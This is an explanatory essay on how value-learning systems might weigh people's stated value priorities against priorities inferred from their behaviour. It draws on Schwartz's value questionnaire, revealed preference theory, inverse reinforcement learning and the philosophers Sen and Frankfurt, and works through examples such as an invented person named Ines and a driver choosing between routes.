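# When Stated Values and Behavior Disagree: Which Should a Value-Learning System Trust?

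## How value priorities are stated and how they are inferred from behavior

A value priority is the importance a person gives to one value, such as privacy, tradition or honesty, relative to others. Researchers learn about value priorities by asking people or by looking at what they choose. The results often differ. For example, someone may put family first on a questionnaire but spend most evenings at the office. Researchers have found similar mismatches in language models, the programs behind chatbots. Value-learning systems estimate someone's value priorities from data in order to act on them, so their designers have to decide what a system should do when the two kinds of data conflict.

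Stated values are value priorities drawn from what someone says in a questionnaire, in a stated comparison (saying which of two options, outcomes or values they prefer) or in the reasons they give for a choice. Revealed values are value priorities that an observer infers from what someone chooses or does. The distinction is unclear in several studies where researchers present a written dilemma and count the action the respondent picks as behavior, although nothing happens as a result.

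### Rankings and weights

In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He distinguishes ten: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for the people one is close to), tradition, conformity and security. People rank these values differently.

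The simplest way to state value priorities is to rank them. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's value system as a set of values and a ranking of them, which may contain ties. A ranking can show that someone puts security above tradition, but not by how much. This is a problem when one option offers slightly more security and another offers far more tradition.

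Weights specify how much each value counts. An option's total is the sum of its scores on each value, each multiplied by the person's weight for that value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver with two routes. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency (a cost in time) and −2.0 on sustainability (a cost in fuel). The highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency weight 2 and sustainability weight 1, the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. The driver takes the highway, even though efficiency matters more to the driver and the city route is faster, because the large saving in fuel outweighs the small loss of time.

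Weights only make sense together with the units of the scores. If we measure time in units half as large, the efficiency scores double to −3.6 and −4.2. With the weights still at 2 and 1, the city route then wins by −9.2 to −9.6.

### What people state

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) collects importance ratings indirectly. Respondents read short portraits of people, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things (power) or someone who likes doing things in an original way (self-direction), and rate how much like them each person is on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The early versions of the PVQ have between 20 and 40 portraits, and a value's score is the mean of the answers to the portraits that describe it. In its documentation of the 21-portrait version, GESIS, a German social science institute, codes "very much like me"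 as 1, so a low score means a high priority. Other researchers code the same answer as 6, so an analyst who overlooks the direction of the coding will reverse the ranking of values.

People also use the scale differently. Some call nearly every portrait very much like them, while others stay in the middle. Schwartz therefore recommends reading each score relative to the person's own mean answer, either by controlling for that mean statistically or by subtracting it (centering). Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi also advise controlling for scale use in *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies. Suppose two people both score 4.5 out of 6 on security, but one has a mean answer of 5.2 and the other 3.6. Their centered scores are −0.7 and +0.9, so security is a low priority for the first and a high priority for the second. Centering doesn't change how one person's values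 rank, since it subtracts the same number from every score. It can remove too much when comparing people, though, because someone who really does care more about everything loses that difference. *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016) specifies which analyses should use centered scores.

Value ratings don't capture conflict between values. A respondent to the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) can give both benevolence and achievement the top rating without trading one against the other. Ratings also leave out the situation. Schwartz intends this because he wants priorities that hold across situations, but a value-learning system has to act in particular ones. Answers also vary over time. When students in Israel retook the PVQ after two weeks and students in Germany after six, the correlations between their first and second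 scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 across the ten values. Because of this variation, even a flawless record of behavior could not match the scores perfectly.

Asking for a comparison between two values forces a choice. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put every pair from a list of 16 values to two language models, in both orders and in five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions. One wording asks which value is more important to uphold, and another asks which should take precedence. Such questions don't specify how much of each value is at stake, so they don't distinguish a trivial breach of privacy set against a grave lie from a serious breach set against a trivial lie. Answers can also form a cycle, such as honesty over privacy, privacy over loyalty and loyalty over honesty, which no ranking can fit. Comparing whole courses of action restores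 some of the context. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) propose a method in which each user compares two sequences of actions once for each value, judging which sequence serves it better, and once overall.

Reasons connect a value to a particular act, unlike ratings or comparisons of values on their own. Liscio and colleagues used a 2020 survey in which 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six energy policies for a Dutch municipality and could then explain their choices. Annotators marked the values in each reason, and counting the mentions gives a ranking. This method relies on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that a person who values something treats it as a reason when deciding, so the value should appear in the explanation. Writing reasons takes more effort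 than ticking boxes, and 500 participants wrote none. People may also leave out a value because it seems obvious to them.

### What choices reveal

A single choice requires no extra effort from the person, but it carries little information. Suppose an observer knows the scores of the driver's two routes but not the weights. The city route is better on efficiency by 0.3, and the highway is better on sustainability by 0.8. If the driver takes the highway, the observer can conclude only that efficiency weighs less than 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, times as much as sustainability. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability would take the highway, and so would one who gives it no weight. Narrowing the range takes many choices with different trade-offs.

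A demonstration is a recorded sequence of actions, such as a whole trip turn by turn, from which a system tries to infer what the person was trying to achieve. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function under which the observed behavior would be a good way to act. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues point out that many reward functions can explain the same behavior. Both papers on learning value systems warn that the one the system infers may misjudge the options the person passed over. For example, it may correctly predict that a driver takes the highway but provide no sound basis for predicting which of two back roads the driver would take if the highway closed. A record of behavior also doesn't cover options the person could not afford or had never heard of.

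### A worked example

Ines, an invented person, rates how well eight portraits describe her, two for each of four values, on a scale where 6 means "very much like me". Her mean rating is 4.0. An observer records how she spends 20 free evenings and assigns each activity to a value. She works late on nine evenings (achievement), handles household accounts and repairs on five (security), joins her parents' traditional weekly dinner on four (tradition) and helps a neighbor on two (benevolence).

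| Value | Answers | Score | Centered score | Stated rank | Evenings | Revealed rank | Difference in rank (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6, 5 | 5.5 | +1.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| Security | 5, 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tradition | 4, 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | 3, 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), summarizes how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n values without ties,

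ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here the squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (4 × 15) = −0.8. The measure is crude with only four values. A random ordering would reach a ρ of 0.8 or higher with any given ranking one time in six, since four of the 24 possible orderings do. Chiu and colleagues use the same measure on 16 values. Some researchers prefer Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves and so accounts for the distances between them. For Ines it is −0.88.

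### Which options serve which values

The observer chose to count Ines's nine late evenings as achievement, and a different choice can change ρ even though her statements and behavior stay the same. Suppose she works late to pay for her brother's medical care. If the observer counts those evenings as benevolence instead, the totals become 11 for benevolence, 5 for security, 4 for tradition and none for achievement, and ρ rises from −0.8 to 1. If the observer counts them toward both values, achievement comes second and ρ is 0.4.

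Any method that infers values from choices needs a table like this, listing the values each option serves. Filling it in is hard because most acts serve several values. Schwartz's example is going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

When value priorities are inferred from choices, the table that links values to options can determine part of the ranking before anyone makes a choice. Liscio and colleagues started with a table that counted a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 of the reasons participants wrote for that policy mentioned it. They scored each value by adding up the points a participant had given to the policies it was relevant to. A participant who divided 100 points among the six policies as 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 got 100 for cost-effectiveness, 80 for cooperation,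 70 for nature and landscape, 60 for leadership and 30 for self-determination. But because cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, it scored 100 for every participant and always came first or tied for first. The researchers used this table only as a starting point, then corrected it for each participant using the reasons that person had written.

Studies of language models also depend on such tables. For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built 15,000 multiple-choice questions from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Language models wrote four options for each question, each meant to express a different Schwartz value, and the researchers counted how often respondents picked each value. Two experts tried to find the option for a given value in a sample of 50 questions and succeeded 91.3% of the time. This is good evidence that readers can recognize the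 intended value, but weaker evidence that people pick an option because of that value. In one question, a separated parent learns that their three-year-old will visit the home of the other parent's new partner, and one option is to propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed. A respondent might choose it out of concern for the child, respect for agreements or a wish to keep some control.

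Chiu and colleagues had a language model list the values behind each action, allowing several per action. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), when the model under test picks an action, every value behind it scores a win and every value behind the rejected action scores a loss. A chess-style rating system then converts the wins and losses into ranks from 1 to 16. A value can therefore rise in rank because it tends to appear alongside a more important one.

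A single table for everyone may also be wrong in principle. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, argue that a value leads a person toward an act only if the person believes the act serves it. Someone who cares about nature but thinks electric cars harm the environment will dislike electric cars, and an observer using the standard table will conclude that this person cares little about nature. The researchers gave 1,724 people descriptions of behavior that presented it as furthering a value, as hindering it, or neutrally. The link between holding the value and favoring the behavior was positive or negative depending on whether people believed the behavior served the value. The experiment measured attitudes and intentions rather than acts, but a table that fails for intentions is unlikely to hold for acts. Such beliefs can also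 differ between countries. Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite earlier research comparing Brazil and the United Kingdom, in which saving water was a typical expression of environmentalism only in Brazil and choice of transport only in the United Kingdom.

### What a gap can mean

Suppose the observer's original figure of −0.8 for Ines stands. There are four ways to explain it.

Ines's statement may be inaccurate, either because she described the person she would like to be or because she doesn't know herself very well. Schwartz considers whether people only claim to hold their values, and responds that in studies from Finland and Israel, people's tendency to present themselves favorably was unrelated to how important they said their values were.

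Ines's behavior may not reflect her values. She may mean to help her neighbor but be too tired by eight o'clock, or her manager may leave her no choice about working late.

Both measurements may also be right but concern different things. Parks-Leduc and colleagues point out that valuing creativity means wanting to be creative and thinking it important, whether or not one acts on it. On this reading, neither measurement needs correcting, because the questionnaire records what Ines cares about and her evenings show how she lives.

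The analyst may also have misread one of the sources, through a wrong entry in the table, a reversed scale or a misunderstood reason. Liscio and colleagues list such misreadings among the causes of conflict between people's choices and the reasons they give, since the software that finds values in people's writing makes mistakes.

The correlation is −0.8 in all these cases, so a value-learning system cannot decide what to do next from that number alone. It also needs a way to decide which source, if either, to trust when the two conflict. It could trust Ines's behavior, on the grounds that she has to give something up when she makes a choice but not when she answers a question. It could instead trust her considered statements, on the grounds that how she spends her evenings also reflects fatigue, habit and a lack of options. It could treat both sources as noisy evidence of one underlying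 ranking and estimate that ranking from the two together. Or it could trust neither until someone has pointed out the conflict to Ines and asked her again.

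## The case for trusting behavior

The main reason to trust behavior over statements is that when people must give up some of one value to get more of another, their choice shows which one they favor. On the nine evenings Ines worked late, she couldn't spend that time with her parents or her neighbor. Her questionnaire required no such tradeoff, since she could have given all eight portraits the top rating.

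People have to live with their choices. Ines can exaggerate her benevolence on a questionnaire without anything making her notice, and she may even win some approval. But if she spends her evenings in a way she dislikes, she feels the effects and can do something different next week. Someone who keeps up a pattern for months has passed up many chances to change it. The argument is weaker for rare decisions, such as choosing a career, because people get little practice at them.

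Behavior also covers matters that nobody thought to ask about. Few value surveys ask how many minutes a driver would give up to save a liter of fuel, but a record of the driver's trips contains evidence of this. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who devised the example of the driver with two routes, also note that estimating value systems from surveys takes a lot of human work, which limits its scale. They expect records of behavior to be relatively easy to collect.

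On a modest version of this view, people's many varied choices are a better guide to their values than what they say they value, even if not every act expresses a value. A system should therefore follow behavior when the two conflict. The economist Murray Rothbard took a stronger position in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), writing that actual choice "reveals, or demonstrates, a man's preferences". Researchers who model choices still commonly prefer behavioral data. Hawkins (2025), in *Stating the revealed preferences of choice*, describes a widespread assumption that such data are the gold standard and that surveys are a last resort.

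### From Samuelson to Russell

In the 1930s, economists explained what people buy by the utility, or satisfaction, they get from it, though most thought utility was impossible to measure. In 1938, Paul Samuelson set out to derive the same conclusions about demand without utility, using only conditions on observable choices (Beck, 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). This work became revealed preference theory.

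The basic condition of revealed preference theory is that someone who picks one option when another is available should not do the reverse on another occasion. Suppose fruit costs $1 a pound and cheese $2, and a shopper buys 6 pounds of fruit and 2 of cheese for $10. She could have had 4 pounds of fruit and 3 of cheese for the same money, so she has revealed that she likes the first basket at least as much. The next week cheese costs $3. If she now pays $13 for the second basket when the first would cost $12, no fixed ranking that places more food above less can explain both purchases.

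Later economists extended the method. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker showed that it has the same implications for demand as the older theory if choices meet further conditions. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Economists now use such functions to predict choices they have not observed. Utility thus returned, but with a different status. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts with choice and treats a preference ordering only as a formal representation of it.

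Beck separates this research program from two philosophical claims that often accompany it: that economists should accept only choices as evidence, and that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. The designer of a value-learning system can accept the first claim without the second, and treat behavior as the best evidence of preferences inside the person.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought a similar idea to artificial intelligence. According to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, one of his principles is that machines should be able to learn human preferences from human behavior. Answering a questionnaire is also behavior, so a designer can't decide what to do about Ines from this principle alone. It supports trusting conduct over statements only when combined with the arguments about cost and coverage.

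In 2000 Russell and Andrew Ng published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, the main technique for putting the principle into practice. Engineers use it to find a hidden quantity behind choices, whereas Samuelson wanted to describe choices without one.

### How inverse reinforcement learning works

The observer starts with a description of the situations the person can face, the actions available in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each new situation. For a driver, the situations might be road segments and the actions the possible turns at the next junction. The observer usually treats all this as known and the driver's preferences as unknown.

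The next step is to assume a form for the reward. A common choice is a weighted sum of features,

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …,

where each f is a measurable feature of an action in a situation, such as the time or fuel that a road segment takes, and each w is the weight the person gives it. Adding up R along a trip gives the trip's total. When the features measure how well an action serves each value, the weights are value priorities.

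The observer then needs a choice model, an assumption about how rewards turn into actions. The simplest model has the person always take the best action, but then a single slip would rule out the true weights. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, use a noisily rational model instead. The probability of taking action a is

P(a) = exp(ηQ(a)) / Σ exp(ηQ(b)),

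where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking a now and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. The number η (eta) is the rationality parameter. At zero the person chooses at random, and as η grows the person takes the best action more and more reliably.

The driver from the earlier example gave efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, so the highway totaled −5.4 and the city route −5.6. The model predicts that the driver takes the highway 55% of the time with η = 1 and 88% of the time with η = 10. Dividing both weights by 3, so that they add up to 1, and raising η to 30 also gives 88%. Only the product of η and the weights affects the prediction, so analysts fix the scale of one or the other.

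The last step is to fit the weights. The observer guesses some weights, compares the model's predictions with the record, and adjusts the guess. Suppose the driver took the highway on 88 of 100 trips, the weights add up to 1, and the observer assumes that η is 30. If efficiency has weight 0.5, the model predicts the highway on almost every trip. The highway is the slower route, so the observer raises the weight of efficiency to lower that prediction. A weight of 0.7 gives 71 highway trips, which is too few, and a weight of two-thirds gives 88, which matches the record.

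The answer depends heavily on the assumed η. The same 88 trips would give efficiency a weight of 0.55 if the observer assumed η = 10, but only 0.12 if the observer assumed η = 3, which would make sustainability by far the more important value. This is because a driver who chooses unreliably must strongly prefer the highway to take it so often. Records from other pairs of routes would help the observer estimate η, but only if the driver's errors really follow the formula. Without such an assumption, no amount of behavior can determine both what a person wants and how rational the person is.

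Instead of fixing one value of η, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis start with probability distributions over η and over reward functions. They draw many candidate pairs and give more weight to those that make the observed actions likely, which produces a range of possible rewards with a probability for each. They report that the method identified preferences accurately even when the observed agent acted suboptimally by its own standards, and that they could then compute ways of acting that served those preferences better than the agent's own behavior had. A system trained on behavior therefore doesn't have to copy people's mistakes. If the choice model is right, the system can learn what an unreliable driver wants and suggest a better route.

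### Simulated firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested what the technique can recover when its assumptions hold. In their method, a system first learns what each value means from comparisons of trajectories (sequences of situations and actions), then learns how much weight one agent gives each value from that agent's behavior alone.

In the first stage, each comparison scores, from 0 to 1, how much better one trajectory serves a single value than another does. The highway's sustainability advantage of 0.8 over the city route becomes a score of 0.69, and its efficiency disadvantage of 0.3 becomes 0.43. A neural network learns to assign rewards to single steps so that their totals reproduce these scores. Where nobody can supply such exact numbers, the researchers suggest asking people to rate each trajectory on a scale. So even this method relies on people's judgments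 to define sustainability, and uses behavior only to infer how important it is. It also assumes that everyone in the group agrees on the meaning, which the experiments by Ponizovskiy and colleagues give reason to doubt.

The second stage is a larger version of the fitting above. The system starts with some weights and computes how often an agent with those weights would take each action in each situation. It compares these counts with the observed agent's and shifts the weights to reduce the difference.

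In the firefighter test, simulated agents respond to a fire in a high-rise building by choosing among seven actions, such as evacuating occupants or preparing equipment. They weigh professionalism, which means following good firefighting practice, against proximity, which means saving as many people as possible even at great risk. The six agents range from one that considers only proximity to one that considers only professionalism. The system recovered the weights each agent gave these values to within about 0.002. It also ranked more than 99% of 1,000 random pairs of trajectories in the order implied by the agents' true weights, including trajectories the agents would never have chosen.

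The road test uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability (less fuel), comfort (lower speeds) and efficiency (less time). For each of ten agents, the system learned to choose the same routes as the agent, apart from ties. The weights it learned were less accurate, as these four agents show.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs of trips ranked correctly |
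|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The agent in the top row gives efficiency twice as much weight as comfort and gives sustainability none. The system estimated about equal weights for efficiency and comfort, and a positive weight for sustainability. Quick routes on these roads also tend to save fuel, so an agent choosing routes only to save time behaves much like one choosing them to save both time and fuel.

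The mistake does no harm until the roads change. Suppose a new road scores 0.2 better on efficiency than the agent's usual route, 0.7 worse on sustainability and the same on comfort. The agent's true weights give the new road an advantage of 0.67 × 0.2 = 0.13, so the agent should take it. The learned weights give 0.447 × 0.2 − 0.148 × 0.7 = −0.01, so a system acting for the agent would stay on the usual route.

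These tests were also easier than learning from people would be. The researchers computed the observed counts from the agents' rules, which is like having unlimited data on each agent's behavior. The randomness in the firefighters' choices came from the same kind of formula that the system used to interpret them, so the system's model of how they chose was correct.

Above all, the researchers built the simulated agents to choose by their weighted values, with anything else mattering only in a tie. The firefighters are never too tired to do what they care about, and the drivers never take the highway out of habit. The agents also never state their priorities, so there are no statements for their behavior to contradict. The results are good evidence that a system can recover priorities from behavior that expresses them, at least when the values don't overlap too much, but they aren't evidence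 about whether Ines's evenings express hers. The researchers say that other motives deserve study and that they haven't yet tried the method on real sequences of decisions.

### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen challenged the step from choice to preference in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). According to *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011), Sen argued that economists care about choices because they take them to reveal something about the person. In Sen's words, the rationale of the approach "lies in this assumption of revelation". He did not deny that economists can describe choices without mentioning anything mental. But if choices revealed nothing about what people want or what makes them better off, economists could not use them to judge whether a market serves people well.

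Sen argued that choices often fail to reveal people's interests, because people also act on commitments, moral rules, religious principles and social norms. He used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by letting the other down, but both end up worse off if both do it than if neither does. Suppose two neighbors can each help maintain a shared path. If both help, each gets a benefit of 3; if neither does, each gets 1. If only one helps, the one who shirks gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each neighbor therefore gains by shirking, whatever the other does. If both help anyway because they think it is right, an observer who infers their interests from their choices will wrongly conclude that each would rather have 3 than 4, when they have only acted as if their interests were different.

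Silva-Leander considers what a choice is evidence of when a person has two rankings of the options, one by self-interest and one by reasoned principle. If the person picks x over y, at least one ranking must favor x, but an observer can't tell which without further information. Defining preference broadly enough to include every motive would avoid the problem, since every choice would then reveal a preference. But "preference" would then mean little more than "behavior", and it would no longer indicate how well the person is doing.

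In one respect, Sen's objection is less damaging for a system that learns values. Schwartz's list includes benevolence, tradition and conformity, so a neighbor who helps out of duty does reveal a value, even while giving up a benefit. But it is hard to tell which value the behavior reveals and whether the person actually holds it. A record of nine late evenings at work is consistent with Ines wanting to succeed, feeling she owes it to her colleagues, or being afraid to leave while everyone else stays.

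To infer what people want from what they do, an observer also has to know what they thought they were doing. Beck repeats an example in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste because she mistook it for avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about her.

### The reply from revealed preference theory

The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), accepts that beliefs matter, but only for describing the options. Sam chose what she took to be avocado over the other things she thought were on offer. A preference is still only a pattern in such choices, so an economist who attributes one to Sam is summarizing what she does or would do and makes no claim about her inner values. On this reading, Sen has shown that choices don't reveal inner values, which the theory was never meant to identify.

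The same approach can handle seemingly inconsistent choices. Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioral reading against philosophers who want economists to treat preferences as mental states. In one of her examples, which Beck discusses, someone drinks coffee one day and tea the next, when she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. Her choices are consistent if an economist treats a drink before a meeting as a different option from the same drink on an ordinary day, and she need not have such a detailed ranking in her head. Economists who make no claims about the mind can apply the theory without settling how people reach decisions, and can apply it to people who reach them in different ways.

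Critics reply that preferences are more than patterns of choice. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, hold that preferences are real phenomena that scientists infer from their effects, as they do electrons. Beck argues that economists can treat preferences as mental states and still leave the details of the mind to psychologists. He adds that on the behavioral reading, a preference for the vegetarian dish is just the pattern of choosing it, so the preference can't explain why someone chose it.

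### Predicting people and serving them

Thoma's reply works well if the goal is only to predict. A traffic planner who uses the Shanghai weights to forecast congestion needs them to match the routes people take. As long as the roads stay the same, it doesn't matter whether drivers care about fuel or only seem to.

A value-learning system acts for a person based on its estimates, so it needs a reason to think that doing so is good for the person or is what the person wants. Suppose such a system manages Ines's calendar. A summary of her evenings supports the prediction that she will work late next Tuesday, but it doesn't justify moving the family dinner to make room for work unless her late evenings show what she cares about. A designer who assumes they do is making a claim about Ines's inner values, and Sen's objection applies again.

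*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) starts from the ideal that economists should defer to people's own views of what is good for them. Thoma defends a method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that relies on some of people's choices but not all. The analyst first discards choices that are clearly mistakes. In her example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth passes over a mince pie because he doesn't know that it is sweet and contains no meat. Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available. If a cafeteria customer takes chocolate or bananas depending on which is nearer, the analyst leaves the two unranked.

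This is probably the most defensible way for a value-learning system to trust behavior. If Ines works late when her colleagues stay and visits her neighbor when they leave early, the system would not conclude that she puts achievement above benevolence. But it would often have no answer. It would also need more than behavior, because the vegetarian's choices alone don't show that he was mistaken about the pie. The simplest way to find out is to ask him, but then the system would be relying on statements to decide which behavior to trust.

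Respect for autonomy is another possible reason to follow behavior. Thoma notes that one can defer to people for this reason while accepting that they may be wrong about what is good for them. A designer could likewise say that how Ines spends her evenings is her business, whatever her reasons. But this is an argument for letting her choose. A value-learning system extends her past choices to decisions she has not made, and respecting her choice to work on nine evenings doesn't give the system permission to choose for her on the tenth.

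## The case for trusting considered statements

A calendar system can get permission to plan Ines's next evening from Ines, but not from a record of her past evenings. If she tells it to keep Thursdays free for dinner with her parents, it has an instruction to follow, which she can withdraw when she changes her mind. People who would trust statements over behavior also make two claims about evidence: people sometimes act on desires they would rather not have, and the reasons they give for a choice show which values lay behind it.

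Considered statements are those people make while weighing particular options or explaining a choice among them. Questionnaire answers often don't meet this definition. Ines may have spent a few seconds on each portrait, with no decision in mind. Someone who trusts considered statements would give more weight to her explanation of why she stayed late on nine evenings than to those answers.

### Following instructions

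OpenAI applies a version of this view to its language models. Its Model Spec publicly describes how it wants the models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what that is.

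A system that trusts considered statements can still use other evidence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions and preferences. A model could use a record of Ines's late evenings to interpret a vague request to plan her week. But if she asks for free Thursdays, it should ordinarily keep them free.

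OpenAI's reason for having models follow instructions is mostly about authority. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the company writes that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and that it would be judging moral questions for everyone if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. This argument would hold even if people's instructions were a poor guide to their values.

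The word "ordinarily" leaves open when a model should look past an instruction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An instruction that contradicts months of behavior would be a difficult case.

### Desires that people disown

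The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" gives a well-known account of unwanted desires. People want things, such as a drink or a promotion, and they also have wants about their wants. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that leads to action. An unwilling addict wants both to take a drug and to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to win. In a passage quoted in notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt writes that an addict who takes the drug anyway can meaningfully say he is moved by "a force other than his own". By contrast, a person Frankfurt calls a "wanton" may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one wins.

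If both addicts take the drug whenever they can, inverse reinforcement learning will assign them the same reward function. A system that served this function would make the drug easier to get, which is the opposite of what the unwilling addict wants. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare explains the difference between the addicts by separating freedom of action, roughly the freedom to do what one wants, from freedom of the will, the freedom to will what one wants. The unwilling addict acts on a desire that he or she does not want to act on.

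Someone who trusts behavior can reply that the unwilling addict may also throw away the supply or book a place in a clinic. These acts are evidence of the wish to stop. But they conflict with the drug taking, so the observer would probably have to ask which acts to trust, as with the vegetarian and the mince pie.

The argument is weaker for ordinary conduct. Ines may enjoy her late evenings, resent them or never have thought about them, and Frankfurt's example doesn't show how often people disown what they do. Second-order volitions can also be bad guides. If Ines grew up in a family that thought of rest as laziness, she may wish she didn't want free evenings, and a system that trusted this wish would give her more work when she needs less.

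### Values as reasons for action

Some philosophers have treated valuing as a form of desiring, but Liscio and colleagues point out that one can value someone else's leadership skills without wanting to have them. Scheffler, in *Equality and Tradition*, describes valuing more broadly, as a favorable attitude that involves reason and emotion and includes treating what one values as a source of reasons.

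In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, Scheffler applies this idea to relationships. Valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means being disposed to treat the other person's needs, interests and desires as reasons for action, including reasons one would not have without the relationship. If Ines values her friendship with her neighbor, his broken fence gives her a reason to help that a stranger's fence would not. If she stays at work that evening anyway, an observer would see only that she didn't help, but her account of the decision could show that she took the friendship into account.

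Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, give the example of Alice, who values online privacy. They would expect her to mention privacy when she and her friends discuss people who share sensitive pictures widely. She may still post a photo of her conference presentation because recognition matters more to her on that occasion. The post alone might suggest that she doesn't care about privacy. But if she never treats privacy as relevant to any decision, she probably doesn't value it.

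This is a good argument for using reasons to identify a person's values, but a weaker one for using them to rank those values. Suppose Alice thinks about privacy before every post and then posts every time. Her reasons show that she cares about privacy, but her posts show that other values repeatedly outweigh it. An analyst who ranked her values only by how often she mentions them could put privacy first.

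People's stated reasons are especially useful for working out which value an act served. Liscio and colleagues mention someone who has installed solar panels and whose motive could be sustainability, saving money, both or neither. The panels look the same in each case. The owner's explanation could correct the observer's table of which options serve which values, at least if the owner thought about those values when deciding.

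### Five ways to combine points and reasons

Siebert and colleagues turned Scheffler's idea into a set of methods, which Liscio and colleagues later extended. Their data come from the energy survey for the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, in which 876 participants wrote 3,229 reasons for how they divided their points. Four annotators identified 18 values in these reasons, and the researchers kept five: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

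Method C uses only choices. It adds up each value's points using the starting table, which links values to policies. Method M (for motivations) counts only how many times a participant mentions each value. It ignores the points, so a reason for a policy with 5 points counts as much as a reason for one with 60.

Method MC starts with the ranking from method C and changes it where it conflicts with participants' stated reasons. If a participant explains their support for a policy by one value, but a value they don't mention ranks higher, MC treats the unmentioned value as irrelevant to that support and removes the points it received from the policy.

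In the earlier example, the participant who divided the points as 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 gave the 30 to letting the market decide. Suppose the participant's only written reason is that this policy provides leadership, which the annotators defined as clarity and control over the energy system.

| Value | Score from points (C) | Points removed | Corrected score (MC) | Mentions (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
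| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Leadership | 60 | 0 | 60 | 1 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Cost-effectiveness and cooperation each lose the 30 points. Nature and landscape also ranks above leadership, but it loses nothing because the starting table doesn't link it to the market policy. Leadership therefore passes cooperation and moves from fourth to third. Method M would put leadership first and leave the other four values tied.

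MC only removes points, which can produce odd results. In another of the paper's examples, a participant cites cooperation as the reason for supporting energy storage, but the starting table links storage to cost-effectiveness and not to cooperation. MC removes the storage points from cost-effectiveness without adding them to cooperation.

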